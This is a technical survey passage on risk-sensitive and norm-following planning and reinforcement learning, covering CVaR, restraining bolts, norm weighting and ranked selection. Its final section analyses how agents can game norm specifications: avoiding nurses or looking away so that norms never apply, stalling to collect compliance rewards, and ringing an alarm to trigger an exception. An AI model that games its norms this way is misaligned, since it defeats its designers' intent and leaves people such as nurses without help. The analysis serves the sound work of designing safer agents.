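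Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to compute a policy for CVaR that depends on past costs. The planner includes the cost so far in the state, uses ordinary dynamic programming to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(Z-\eta)^+]$ for each candidate $\eta$, and picks the $\eta$ with the lowest overall value. The extra variable can make the model very large, and many researchers have considered the method inefficient. In *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, Meggendorfer (2022) minimises the CVaR of the cost an agent accumulates before reaching a goal, and finds this feasible on several models of moderate size.

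Planning is easier when costs do not accumulate. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study two such payoffs: a value that depends only on which target state the agent reaches first, and a long-run average. For a single payoff, they can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets given limits on expectation, VaR and CVaR. For target states, they try each possible value of VaR. For each one, a linear program finds how often the policy should reach each target and picks out the worst fraction of those results.

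If the only requirement is a limit on CVaR, a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is enough. Adding a requirement on the expected value can make randomising necessary, but randomising can also lower CVaR. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 5 for each action, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss lowers it to 3.75.

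### A mistake in a popular algorithm

Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the cost so far. Their method uses the fact that CVaR is also the expected value under the worst change to the probabilities that makes no outcome more than $1/a$ times as likely. The change can be pictured as the work of an adversary with a limited budget for making bad outcomes more likely. The risk level records how much of the budget is left, and the planner finds the best action for every state and every remaining amount.

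*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely starting states and $a=0.5$, and higher numbers are better. In one state, the agent receives 10 whatever it does. In the other, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 100 and a 0.4 chance of −50.

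If the agent declines the gamble, the worst half of its results averages 0. If it accepts, that half consists of the losses of 50 and some of the 10s, and averages −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4. It lets the agent choose whether to gamble after the adversary has fixed its changes, whereas a real policy must work against every change the adversary might make.

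The method still correctly measures the CVaR of a fixed policy, and the error appears only when the planner searches for the best policy. Hau and colleagues list several later papers that rely on the result, including some that apply it to automated driving. The algorithm of Rigter and colleagues also builds on it, so their guarantee of an optimal CVaR does not hold in general. Methods that track the cost so far do not have this flaw. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition works for VaR.

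### Measuring risk at every step

A nested risk measure keeps the agent's plans consistent by applying CVaR again at each step:

$$V(s)=\min_u \mathrm{CVaR}_a\big[c(s,u,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $u$ is an action, $s'$ is the random next state and $c$ is the violation cost of the step. In the example with two deliveries, the robot takes the corridor both times, even after a collision. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly in this way.

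Nested CVaR is harder to interpret because it is not the average over the worst fraction of whole runs. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), which plans with nested CVaR by searching a tree of possible futures, treats it as a distinct objective from ordinary CVaR. Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot with probability 0.1 and its brakes then slip with probability 0.1. The chance of a collision is 0.01, so ordinary CVaR at $a=0.1$ is $0.01\times 1000/0.1=100$. Nested CVaR is 1000 once the person has stepped out, and therefore also 1000 at the start, the same as for a certain collision. If the designer models both events as one step, nested CVaR is also 100.

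*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses a simpler method for agents that cannot observe their state directly. The planner applies CVaR to the cost of each step and then minimises the expected total, so any existing planner can use the method by changing its cost function. But the method may underestimate the risk of a whole run when high costs at different steps tend to occur together. Suppose a lift breaks down on one delivery in ten and makes the robot ten minutes late. Once the robot knows that the lift is broken, each late minute is certain, so CVaR adds nothing to its cost. If the whole delay costs 20, the expected total is only 2, although the worst tenth of deliveries cost 20 each.

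### One total or a separate measure for each norm

All the calculations so far apply the risk measure to the weighted sum of violations. A designer could instead rank the norms, minimise the CVaR of violations of the most serious one, and use the others only to break ties. If norm A ranks highest, the robot still waits at every level of $a$, so adding risk aversion to a strict ranking doesn't change its behaviour in this example.

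It can even lead to a more dangerous choice. Suppose waiting is impossible and $a=0.001$. In the worst thousandth of trips, both the hall and the corridor always lead to a collision, so they tie on norm A. The hall then ranks first on the lower norms, although it is four times as dangerous. Comparing the expected number of collisions would rank the corridor first.

Measuring each norm separately also fails to show whether violations occur together. Suppose the robot is five minutes late on one delivery in ten and spends six minutes in the restricted corridor on one in ten. At $a=0.1$, the two norms have CVaRs of 10 and 6 whether or not the violations occur on the same deliveries. The CVaR of the weighted sum is 16 if they always do and 10 if they never do.

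Planning is also harder with several measures. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that deciding whether a policy can meet separate CVaR limits on several payoffs is NP-hard. A planner that ranks norms faces a similar problem, because it must keep the CVaR of every higher-ranked norm at its best value while improving that of the next one.

A designer might instead keep the robot's task separate from its norms. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that maximise reward while keeping a risk measure of a separate cost, such as its CVaR, below a limit. Makarova and Abbas point out that methods with risk constraints are not designed to enforce logical constraints. An automaton could supply the cost, but someone would still have to decide how to count each violation.

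*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) puts risk measures inside the formulas. A basic statement such as "the distance to people is at least one metre" becomes a statement about the risk that the robot is closer, given its uncertainty about positions. The planner combines these statements with the usual operators, such as "always". This approach suits a robot with imperfect sensors, but it controls the risk at each moment rather than the total violation over a run.

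### Chance and doubt

The figure of 0.004 for the hall is an estimate. Suppose the hospital thinks the true chance of a collision is 0.001 with probability 0.9, and 0.031 with probability 0.1 because staff use the hall as a shortcut. The average is still 0.004, so for a single delivery this uncertainty changes neither the expected cost nor the CVaR.

Uncertainty about the collision probability matters a great deal over many deliveries, because the robot uses the same hall every time. If the hall is the dangerous kind, 500 trips cause 15.5 collisions on average. The CVaR of the total at $a=0.1$ is then at least 15,500, compared with about 4,740 when the hospital was sure the probability was 0.004. Waiting, at 5,000, is now better than using the hall.

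A robust MDP handles such doubt with a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible transition functions. The planner minimises the expected cost under the worst of them:

$$\min_\pi\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{T}[Z]$$

With both estimates in the set, a trip through the hall has a worst-case cost of 31, so the robot takes the corridor at 7. The result depends heavily on which models the designer includes, since one far-fetched model can decide the choice. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) offers a compromise that averages over chance within each model and then applies CVaR to the uncertainty about which model is right. Depending on the level $a$, this objective ranges from the plain average to the worst case. For $a$ of at least 0.1, the hall costs $1+3/a$, so the robot prefers the corridor when $a$ is below 0.5.

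The adversary in Chow's method shows that guarding against bad luck is mathematically close to guarding against wrong probability estimates. The hall's CVaR of 40 at $a=0.1$ is also its expected cost if collisions are ten times as likely as the hospital thinks. A designer can therefore choose $a$ based on how wrong the estimates might be. But a planner that uses a single $a$ for both purposes must be equally cautious about wrong estimates and ordinary bad luck.

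Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply this kind of uncertainty to temporal-logic planning. In their model, an action leads to a set of states with known probability, but the agent does not know how likely each state within the set is. Their planner finds a robust policy for an LTL task, and they tested it on a simulated mobile robot in a world of hexagonal cells. The objective is still to satisfy the formula, so the method gives no way to choose between violations when the agent cannot satisfy all its norms.

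### Regret instead of a risk measure

Most experiments with risk-sensitive planners measure travel time, money or distance from obstacles, and few deal with norms explicitly. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from ethics and uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible at the time. In one of the paper's examples, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. The company will regret choosing the beauty product because it missed the chance to save lives, but it will not regret choosing the research, even if the research fails, because the risk was reasonable.

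*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) applied this procedure to single decisions, and Kolker and colleagues extend it to policies in an MDP. According to a given moral theory, an outcome of one policy gives grounds for regret if two things are true of some other policy:

- One of its outcomes is better by that theory.
- Its expected result was also better by that theory before the agent acted.

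A policy's "non-acceptability" is the sum, over the theories, of the probability that it ends in an outcome with grounds for regret. The planner first discards every policy that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one, then picks the remaining policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

If the only theory is to minimise expected cost, the policy with the lowest expected cost never gives grounds for regret, so the method adds no caution. Suppose instead that the medicine robot has one theory about collisions and another about lateness and trespassing, with equal rank. Waiting always gives grounds for regret over the delay, so it scores 1. The corridor scores 1.001 and the hall 0.004, so the robot takes the hall. It would do so even if a collision were certain to kill, because the score measures the probability of regret, not its severity. The robot's caution comes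 entirely from how the theories are ranked. If the theory about collisions ranks higher, it blocks objections to the delay, so waiting scores 0 and the robot waits.

The experiment concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. A new supply arrives in 200 minutes. In each ten-minute step, Hal dies with probability 0.6 if he has no insulin, and Carla dies with probability 0.1 if he has taken hers.

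| Theories and ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steals | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing of the same rank | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, above Carla's welfare | Steals and leaves as much money as he can | 0.147 |

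Kolker and colleagues say the compensation caused the fall from 0.237 to 0.147. But Carla's welfare also ranks lower in the last run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the compensation. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a model with 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

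### Violations that do not average out

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use CVaR to judge agents after training. An agent with one violation in every episode has the same average as an agent with ten violations in every tenth episode and none in the rest. CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is one violation for the first agent and ten for the second. They observe that an agent's good behavior in the next episode does not bring back a creature that died in a bad one.

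They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which breaking a rule earns more points. The rules forbid killing harmless creatures, harvesting more than eight units of wood, and killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away. The comparison that bears most directly on risk is between three ways of training:

| Method | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight on violations | 2.20 |
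| Penalty that adjusts until the average number of violations meets a limit | 1.14 |
| Limit of one violation within each episode | 1.04 |

The agents in this comparison earned about the same average reward. Singh and colleagues could not tell the methods apart on a plot of average reward against average violations. But the difference between 1.14 and 1.04 is small, and they trained each version only three times.

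Once the agent exceeds the limit on violations within an episode, it receives almost no credit for the game reward. The agent receives running totals of its violations as an extra input, much like the cost so far in Bäuerle and Ott's method. Violations within the limit incur only a small penalty, which Singh and colleagues deliberately set below what a killing earns. The agent therefore has a reason to commit as many violations as the limit allows, so a limit of one killing per episode can lead to one killing in most episodes.

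## Learning to respect ranked norms without a model of the world

The medicine robot's planner has relied on two figures, a 0.004 chance of a collision in the hall and a 0.001 chance in the corridor. In a new hospital nobody knows these figures, and for many environments nobody could write down all the transition probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner cannot work without them, and neither can the ranked planner from 2020. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries actions and observes what happens. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The most common method, Q-learning, corrects this estimate after every step:

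$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring.

Suppose each delivery is a single step, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the robot's estimate for the hall is −4. One collision changes the estimate to $0.9\times(-4)+0.1\times(-1000)=-103.6$. The robot then needs 23 uneventful trips through the hall before the hall again looks better than waiting. A lower learning rate makes the estimate steadier but slower to improve. At any learning rate, the robot learns how bad collisions are only by colliding. The experiments described below all took place in simulated worlds, where collisions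 do no harm.

### A theorem prover that filters actions

One way to add norms to such an agent is to check its choices without changing how it learns. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced a module that does this, the normative supervisor, in 2021. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can override a rule. Neufeld distinguishes strict rules, which always hold ("sparrows are birds"), from defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them ("birds fly"). A third kind, the defeater, can block a conclusion but cannot prove one. For example, "robots must stay out of the corridor" could be a defeasible rule, and "in an emergency, robots may enter" a defeater. During an emergency, the defeater would prevent the theorem prover from deriving the prohibition.

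In each state, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It translates the state's labels into facts and the norms into rules.
2. It runs a theorem prover called SPINdle to find out which of the available actions are forbidden.
3. It removes those actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest $Q$.
4. If every action is forbidden, it counts how many applicable rules each action conflicts with and allows only the actions with the fewest conflicts.

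The last step picks an action that is least-violating only at the present moment. The agent's estimates contain no information about the norms, so the agent may enter a situation where every action is forbidden, even if it could have avoided this earlier.

A version from 2022 therefore used the norms during learning. The agent learned a second Q-function, with a reward of −1 for every non-compliant action and 0 otherwise, and maximised this before considering its task. The size of the penalty made no difference, because the agent never added it to the task reward. However, the penalty was the same however serious the violation. Neufeld tested this on the merchant that has to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, surrender its goods. On a map where the merchant had to cross a dangerous area, every action inside the area broke the main duty to avoid it. Fighting and surrendering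 therefore both received −1, and the merchant fought because that was better for its task.

The violation count that Neufeld added in 2024 solves this. A violation is now anything that the prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be true. The agent narrows down its actions in three steps:

- It keeps the actions with the lowest expected discounted number of non-compliant steps.
- Among these, it keeps the actions that cause the fewest violations now.
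- Among these, it takes the one that is best for its task.

The merchant now surrendered its goods. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the detour around it would have forced it through two others. The original supervisor compares only the actions available at the moment, so it could not have made this choice.

The first of these criteria counts the steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm, regardless of how many it breaks. An agent would therefore rather break three norms in one step than one norm in each of two steps. The count also treats all norms as equally serious, and Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work. The logic cannot express norms that apply over time, such as deadlines.

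Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow. Neufeld instead runs it before training, once for every action and every combination of the propositions that the norms mention, and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds for the merchant. Three thousand training episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. But the table doubles in size with each additional proposition.

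### Restraining bolts

Automata can provide the memory that the supervisor lacks. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after the *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey. A designer gives the agent a list of LTLf formulas and a reward for satisfying each one. An automaton tracks each formula, as in a product MDP. The agent observes the automata's states along with the state of the world, so it can use ordinary Q-learning without knowing any probabilities.

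The normative restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues punish violations instead, partly because rewards for compliance can tempt an agent to prolong its run. Each norm has a violation specification $\varphi_i$ and a punishment $r_i$. With $R$ as the reward for the task, the agent learns from

$$R'(q_1,\dots,q_n,s,a)=R(s,a)-\sum_{i\,:\,\varphi_i\text{ violated now}}r_i$$

After each violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. Suppose the medicine robot has to keep its box locked from loading until arrival, and *loaded* is true only at the step when the robot loads the box:

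| Step | Label | State before | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*loaded*, *locked*} | idle | no violation | in force |
| 2 | { } | in force | violation | in force |
| 3 | { } | in force | violation | in force |
| 4 | {*arrived*, *locked*} | in force | no violation | idle |

The automaton detects the violation at step 3 because it returns to its previous state. If it returned to *idle*, it would miss this violation, since the robot loads the box only once. For an achievement obligation such as "deliver before noon", the automaton should return to the start, since a missed deadline is a single violation.

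Under the reset rule for maintenance obligations, a robot that never locks the box is punished only once, however long the trip. If the box is already unlocked when the robot loads it, the automaton goes directly from *idle* to a violation and then returns to *idle*. A designer can fix this by making *loaded* true for as long as the medicine is in the box.

Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a punishment of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender when attacked there. The merchant surrendered in the first area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second. They note that without resets it would not have avoided the second area, because the punishment would have been the same whether or not it did. They found the two numbers by trial and error, and a designer with other norms or another map would have to search again.

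### From a ranking to weights

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning) presents a method that calculates the punishments. The designer supplies only the violation specifications and their order of priority, which together form an ordered normative restraining bolt. Each norm has its own value function, based on a reward of −1 for every violation:

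$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t v_{i,t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent violates norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agent seeks a prioritised compliance policy, which is optimal from every state under the lexicographic objective. The objective here uses a count of violations instead of suspension costs.

The paper proves four theorems:

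- If a policy is optimal for every norm at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.
- Such a policy exists if every state offers an action that is optimal for all the norms.
- A prioritised compliance policy exists for any ranking without ties, even if the norms conflict.
- If the weights come from the calculation described below, every policy that maximises the weighted sum of the norms' values and the task's value is a prioritised compliance policy.

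The last theorem is the most useful in practice, because it lets an ordinary learner with a single reward follow a ranking.

To find the weights, the designer first computes a convex hull. Every policy has a list of values, one for each norm and one for the task. The convex hull contains the policies that are best under at least one choice of weights. Convex hull value iteration, published by Barrett and Narayanan in 2008, finds the hull much as ordinary value iteration finds a single best value, but it stores a set of lists for each state. To update an action, it combines the lists of the possible next states, discounts them and adds the immediate rewards. It then merges the sets for all actions and removes any list that is not best under any weights.

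The designer picks the list $V^*$ that the ranking prefers. A linear program then finds the smallest weights $r_i$ for which this list beats every other list in the hull:

$$\sum_i r_iV_i^{*}(s)+V_R^{*}(s)\;\ge\;\sum_i r_iV_i^{\pi}(s)+V_R^{\pi}(s)+\epsilon$$

$V_R$ is the value of the task, whose weight is fixed at 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

Suppose the medicine robot ranks punctuality (norm B) above staying out of the restricted corridor (norm C), and the hall is closed. For simplicity, each late delivery and each trip through the corridor counts as one violation. The robot has three plans:

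| Plan | Violations of B | Violations of C | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver through the corridor | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Deliver, then fetch an optional second load | 0 | 2 | 70 |

The ranking selects a single delivery. For this plan to beat fetching the second load, $30-r_C$ must exceed $70-2r_C$, so $r_C$ must be above 40. For it to beat staying in the dock, $30-r_C$ must exceed $-r_B$, so $r_B$ must be above $r_C-30$, which is just over 10 when $r_C$ is just over 40.

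The lower-ranked norm gets about four times the weight of the higher-ranked one. Punctuality needs little weight because the task reward already encourages the robot to set out, but the corridor norm has to outweigh the reward for a second trip. The weights also depend on each other. If a designer raised $r_C$ to 100 and left $r_B$ at 11, the robot would stay in the dock and break its most important norm.

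### What the merchant learned

The merchant experiments show the same pattern. The merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. The algorithm gave the top norm a weight of 15.5 and the second 57.5. With these weights, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market before sunset and avoided another dangerous area on a route with more resources. As in the robot example, the top norm's weight is probably low because the merchant already earns a reward for selling its goods at the market.

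Another experiment repeated the contrary-to-duty case with the calculated weights, which were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to surrender. Both are a little over half of the hand-picked weights, 5 and 120, but the merchant behaved the same way.

Separate value functions also make it possible to suspend a norm after training. At each step $t$, the agent takes the action that maximises

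$$Q_R(s,a)+\sum_i r_i\,f_i(t)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is 1 if norm $i$ is in force and 0 if it is not. The designer may have to solve the linear program again but does not have to recompute the convex hull. In the experiment, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood, with a weight of 88.1. A permission to cut wood when it carried none came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second and took no more after that.

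When a norm is suspended this way, the agent's choices are not always the best ones for the remaining norms. This is because each $Q_i$ predicts what will happen if the agent follows its trained policy after the current action, and that policy takes all the norms into account, including the suspended one.

Computing the hull also takes a lot of time and memory. The hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every product state. For the merchant's small grid and two norms, the calculation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. To save time, the implementation requires the preferred policy to win only from the merchant's starting state. The guarantee therefore does not cover places the merchant would never reach from there by following its policy.

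A more basic difficulty is that value iteration uses transition probabilities. The agent can learn without a model once it has the weights, but calculating the weights requires a model or an estimate of one. A hospital that knows nothing about its corridors could train a robot with given punishments but could not use this method to calculate them.

### Neural networks and Pac-Man

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with a number for every action in every product state, which is impossible in large environments. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces this table with a neural network, trained with one of two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly. Both take the current state of every automaton as part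 of the network's input.

They tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating food pellets in a maze and loses if one of two ghosts catches it. Two special pellets make the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost is then worth 200 points. The norms were:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- Vegetarian: the same, except that the blue ghost is allowed.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
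- Penalty: after eating a ghost, stop for a turn.

Computing a convex hull was infeasible, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for the weights. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5000. They trained five policies per combination and gave each combination the score

$$\zeta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\Big]+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\frac{\textit{viol}_i}{\textit{maxViol}}\Big]$$

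$G$ is the reward from the game, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. $\textit{viol}_i$ is the number of violations of norm $i$ in a game, and $\textit{maxViol}$ is the highest number possible. $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$, with higher numbers for more important norms. A large $b$ makes the score follow the ranking almost strictly. Neufeld and colleagues chose $b=10$ so that a small risk of violating the top norm would not outweigh everything else, as it can under a strict ranking.

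When the hungry norm ranks above the vegetarian one, a missed deadline lowers the score by $10^2=100$. A game offers at most two orange ghosts, so eating one lowers the score by $10/2=5$. One missed deadline therefore counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts, which is the kind of exchange rate that a ranking was meant to avoid. In tests, raising $b$ improved compliance with the hungry norm only slightly and caused many more violations of the vegetarian norm.

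These are the averages per game for the better algorithm on each set of norms:

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 ghosts eaten | 84% | 1490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 ghosts | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 forbidden ghosts | 90% | 1214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 missed deadlines | 83% | 1441 |
| Hungry above vegan | PPO | 0.036 missed deadlines, 1.03 ghosts | 82% | 909 |
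| Hungry above vegan, with penalty | PPO | 0.033 missed deadlines, 1.10 ghosts, 0.003 failures to stop | 90% | 1030 |

When the hungry and vegan norms conflict, the agent has to eat one ghost to meet the deadline, so 1.03 is close to the best possible result. But with the same weights, DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games. Under the theorem for ordered restraining bolts, any learner that finds an optimal policy for the right weights also follows the ranking, but a neural network may not find one. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter as much as the weights.

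The deep version also loses other guarantees. The search tries only some combinations of weights, so it may miss better ones, and it does not look for the smallest weights that work. Neufeld and colleagues also combine all the rewards into one because standard deep-learning software does not support several objectives. The agent therefore lacks the separate value for each norm that made it possible to suspend a norm after training. In the merchant's world, their search found different weights from the earlier ones, but the merchant learned the same policy.

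The search also takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. A search over 100 combinations, with five policies for each, would take about 2,500 hours on a single core, although the runs can happen in parallel.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately. They broke the vegetarian norm about twice as often as the agents in the table because the frightened ghosts' colors are hard to tell apart. Training failed for the conflicting norms. The punishment for eating a ghost is immediate, but the punishment for a missed deadline comes long after the agent chooses not to eat a ghost, so the agent has trouble learning what caused it.

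### Selecting actions with a margin

A learner can also follow a ranking of norms without assigning them weights, by comparing its estimates one norm at a time. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent with two Q-functions. $Q_V$ predicts violations as a negative number, and $Q_R$ predicts the reward for the task. The agent keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and then picks the one among them with the highest $Q_R$.

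During training, simulated stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police exchange arguments to determine what counts as a violation. For example, a taxi may stop on the road to pick up a passenger unless there is a parking spot nearby.

Strict selection does not suit learned estimates well, because they are never exact. An agent may reject an action with a value of 0.998 in favor of one with 0.999 when the difference is only noise. Alcaraz therefore proposes $\delta$-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within a margin $\delta$ of the best. He gives this example:

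| Action | $Q_V$ | $Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict selection chooses a. With $\delta=0.3$, the agent keeps a and c and chooses c because it has the higher task reward.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst $Q_V$. At 10%, the margin in this example is 0.1, and the agent chooses a. If a fourth action with a $Q_V$ of −10 and no task reward becomes available, the margin grows to 1, and the agent chooses b, which has five times as many expected violations as c. The agent becomes less careful because of an option it would never take. A fixed margin avoids this problem.

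Alcaraz tested strict selection and $\delta$-lexicographic selection on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a building without speeding, driving on the pavement or stopping illegally on the road. The agents trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. On the basic map, they quickly learned to avoid violations and earned nearly the highest reward possible without committing any.

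A human operator can also override a norm by marking it as active or suspended in the agent's input. To prepare an agent for this, Alcaraz trained it on a version of the map that activated the speed limit at random with a probability of 10%, even when an exception would otherwise have lifted it. Unlike the merchant, whose designer changes the weights after training, this taxi learns during training how to act when someone changes a norm's status. But the operator can only override norms that were part of the training.

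On another map, the taxi can take a shortcut across a single square of pavement. Without discounting, the shortcut lowers $Q_V$ by 1 because the violation is certain, so the taxi takes it only if $\delta$ is at least 1. With a margin that large, the taxi could also break a norm at later steps, because the rule does not record how much of the margin it has already used. A planner that applies slack separately in each state has the same problem.

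## How an agent can evade norms while counting few violations

A violation count is only a stand-in for what people wanted when they wrote the norms. An agent that minimises the count may find ways to lower it that those people would reject. It can prevent the situation where a norm applies, or bring about an exception to the norm. It can also enter a situation where every action breaks some norm, if the scoring rule excuses violations in such situations.

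### Keeping a norm by preventing its condition

A conditional norm such as "whenever $p$, $q$", written $G(p\rightarrow q)$, is vacuously true of every run in which $p$ never happens. The violation specification $F(p\wedge\neg q)$ is false of such a run, so a planner counts no violation.

Suppose the medicine robot must help any nurse who asks. On its usual route past the nurses' station, a nurse asks with probability 0.3, and the robot fails to help with one request in five. It therefore expects 0.06 violations per delivery on this route, and 0 on a back route where nobody can ask. If this norm ranks above the robot's task, the robot takes the back route however long it is, and it would do the same if it failed only one request in a thousand. If each failure instead carries a penalty of 10 points, the back route avoids an expected penalty of 0.6 points, so the robot takes it only if the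 extra distance reduces its reward by less than that.

Engineers who verify hardware and software have a similar problem. A model checker, a program that tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula, may report that a circuit grants every request when the circuit never receives one. Ilan Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting such results in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a larger class of temporal formulas. The method checks whether some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For example, replacing $q$ with "false" in $G(p\rightarrow q)$ gives $G\neg p$. If the system satisfies this formula too, $q$ did not affect the result.

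A designer can test a policy the same way by computing the probability that $p$ ever happens. If a nurse asks for help on 30% of deliveries when the robot ignores the norm, and on none when it follows the norm, the robot is keeping the norm by avoiding nurses.

A vacuous result for a circuit usually means that someone has made a mistake, but an agent can be right to prevent a norm's condition from arising. A courier who cannot deliver by noon should not promise to, and promising nothing satisfies the norm "deliver what you promise". A robot that has to slow down near people may reasonably choose an empty hall. The condition of a contrary-to-duty obligation is itself a violation of the main norm, so the main norm requires the agent to prevent it.

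The nurse's case is different because she still needs help when the robot avoids her and prevents her from requesting it. When the courier makes no promise, nobody relies on one. The difference is whether preventing $p$ also removes the reason for $q$, and the formula does not contain this information.

A designer could add a norm that requires the robot to pass the nurses' station on every round. Redefining $p$ as "a nurse needs help" would also work, but only if the labels are accurate. If the labels come from the robot's own sensors, the robot can keep $p$ false by not looking. Similarly, a robot that must stop when its sensor detects a person ahead could avoid violations by pointing the sensor away from its path.

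### Rewarding compliance and punishing violations

Vacuous satisfaction becomes a bigger problem if the agent earns a reward for compliance. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and ends the run, and the robot also earns $c$ points for every minute in which it satisfies "if a person is near, be slow". With a discount factor of 0.99, delivering now is worth 10, and waiting a minute before delivering is worth

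$$c+0.99\times 10=c+9.9$$

The robot waits if $c$ is greater than 0.1. It faces the same choice every minute, so it never delivers. With $c=1$, waiting forever earns it 100 points, even in an empty storeroom, where it satisfies the norm vacuously every minute.

For this reason, normative restraining bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* explains that the agent then earns nothing for complying while no norm is in force, so it has no reason to extend its run. In the example, each compliant minute earns 0, and waiting reduces the value of the delivery from 10 to 9.9.

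Where violations are hard to avoid, punishment can create the opposite motive, to end the run early if the robot can. If it expects to lose half a point a minute for the next 30 minutes in a crowded ward, it would lose about 15 points to finish a delivery worth 10. Punishing violations also doesn't stop the robot from taking the back route to avoid nurses or from bringing about an exception, since neither incurs punishment.

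### Bringing about an exception

Suppose a hospital forbids the medicine robot to use a gate unless an alarm is ringing, and the robot can reach the alarm button. The rewards are invented:

| Option | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Use the gate without the alarm | 1 | 11 |
| Ring the alarm, then use the gate | 0 | 10 |
| Take a detour | 0 | 6 |

A robot that minimises violations first and then maximises reward rings the alarm. Giving the norm any weight above 1 does not change this, because there is no violation for the weight to multiply. The designer could add a norm against false alarms, but would have to anticipate every exception the robot can cause.

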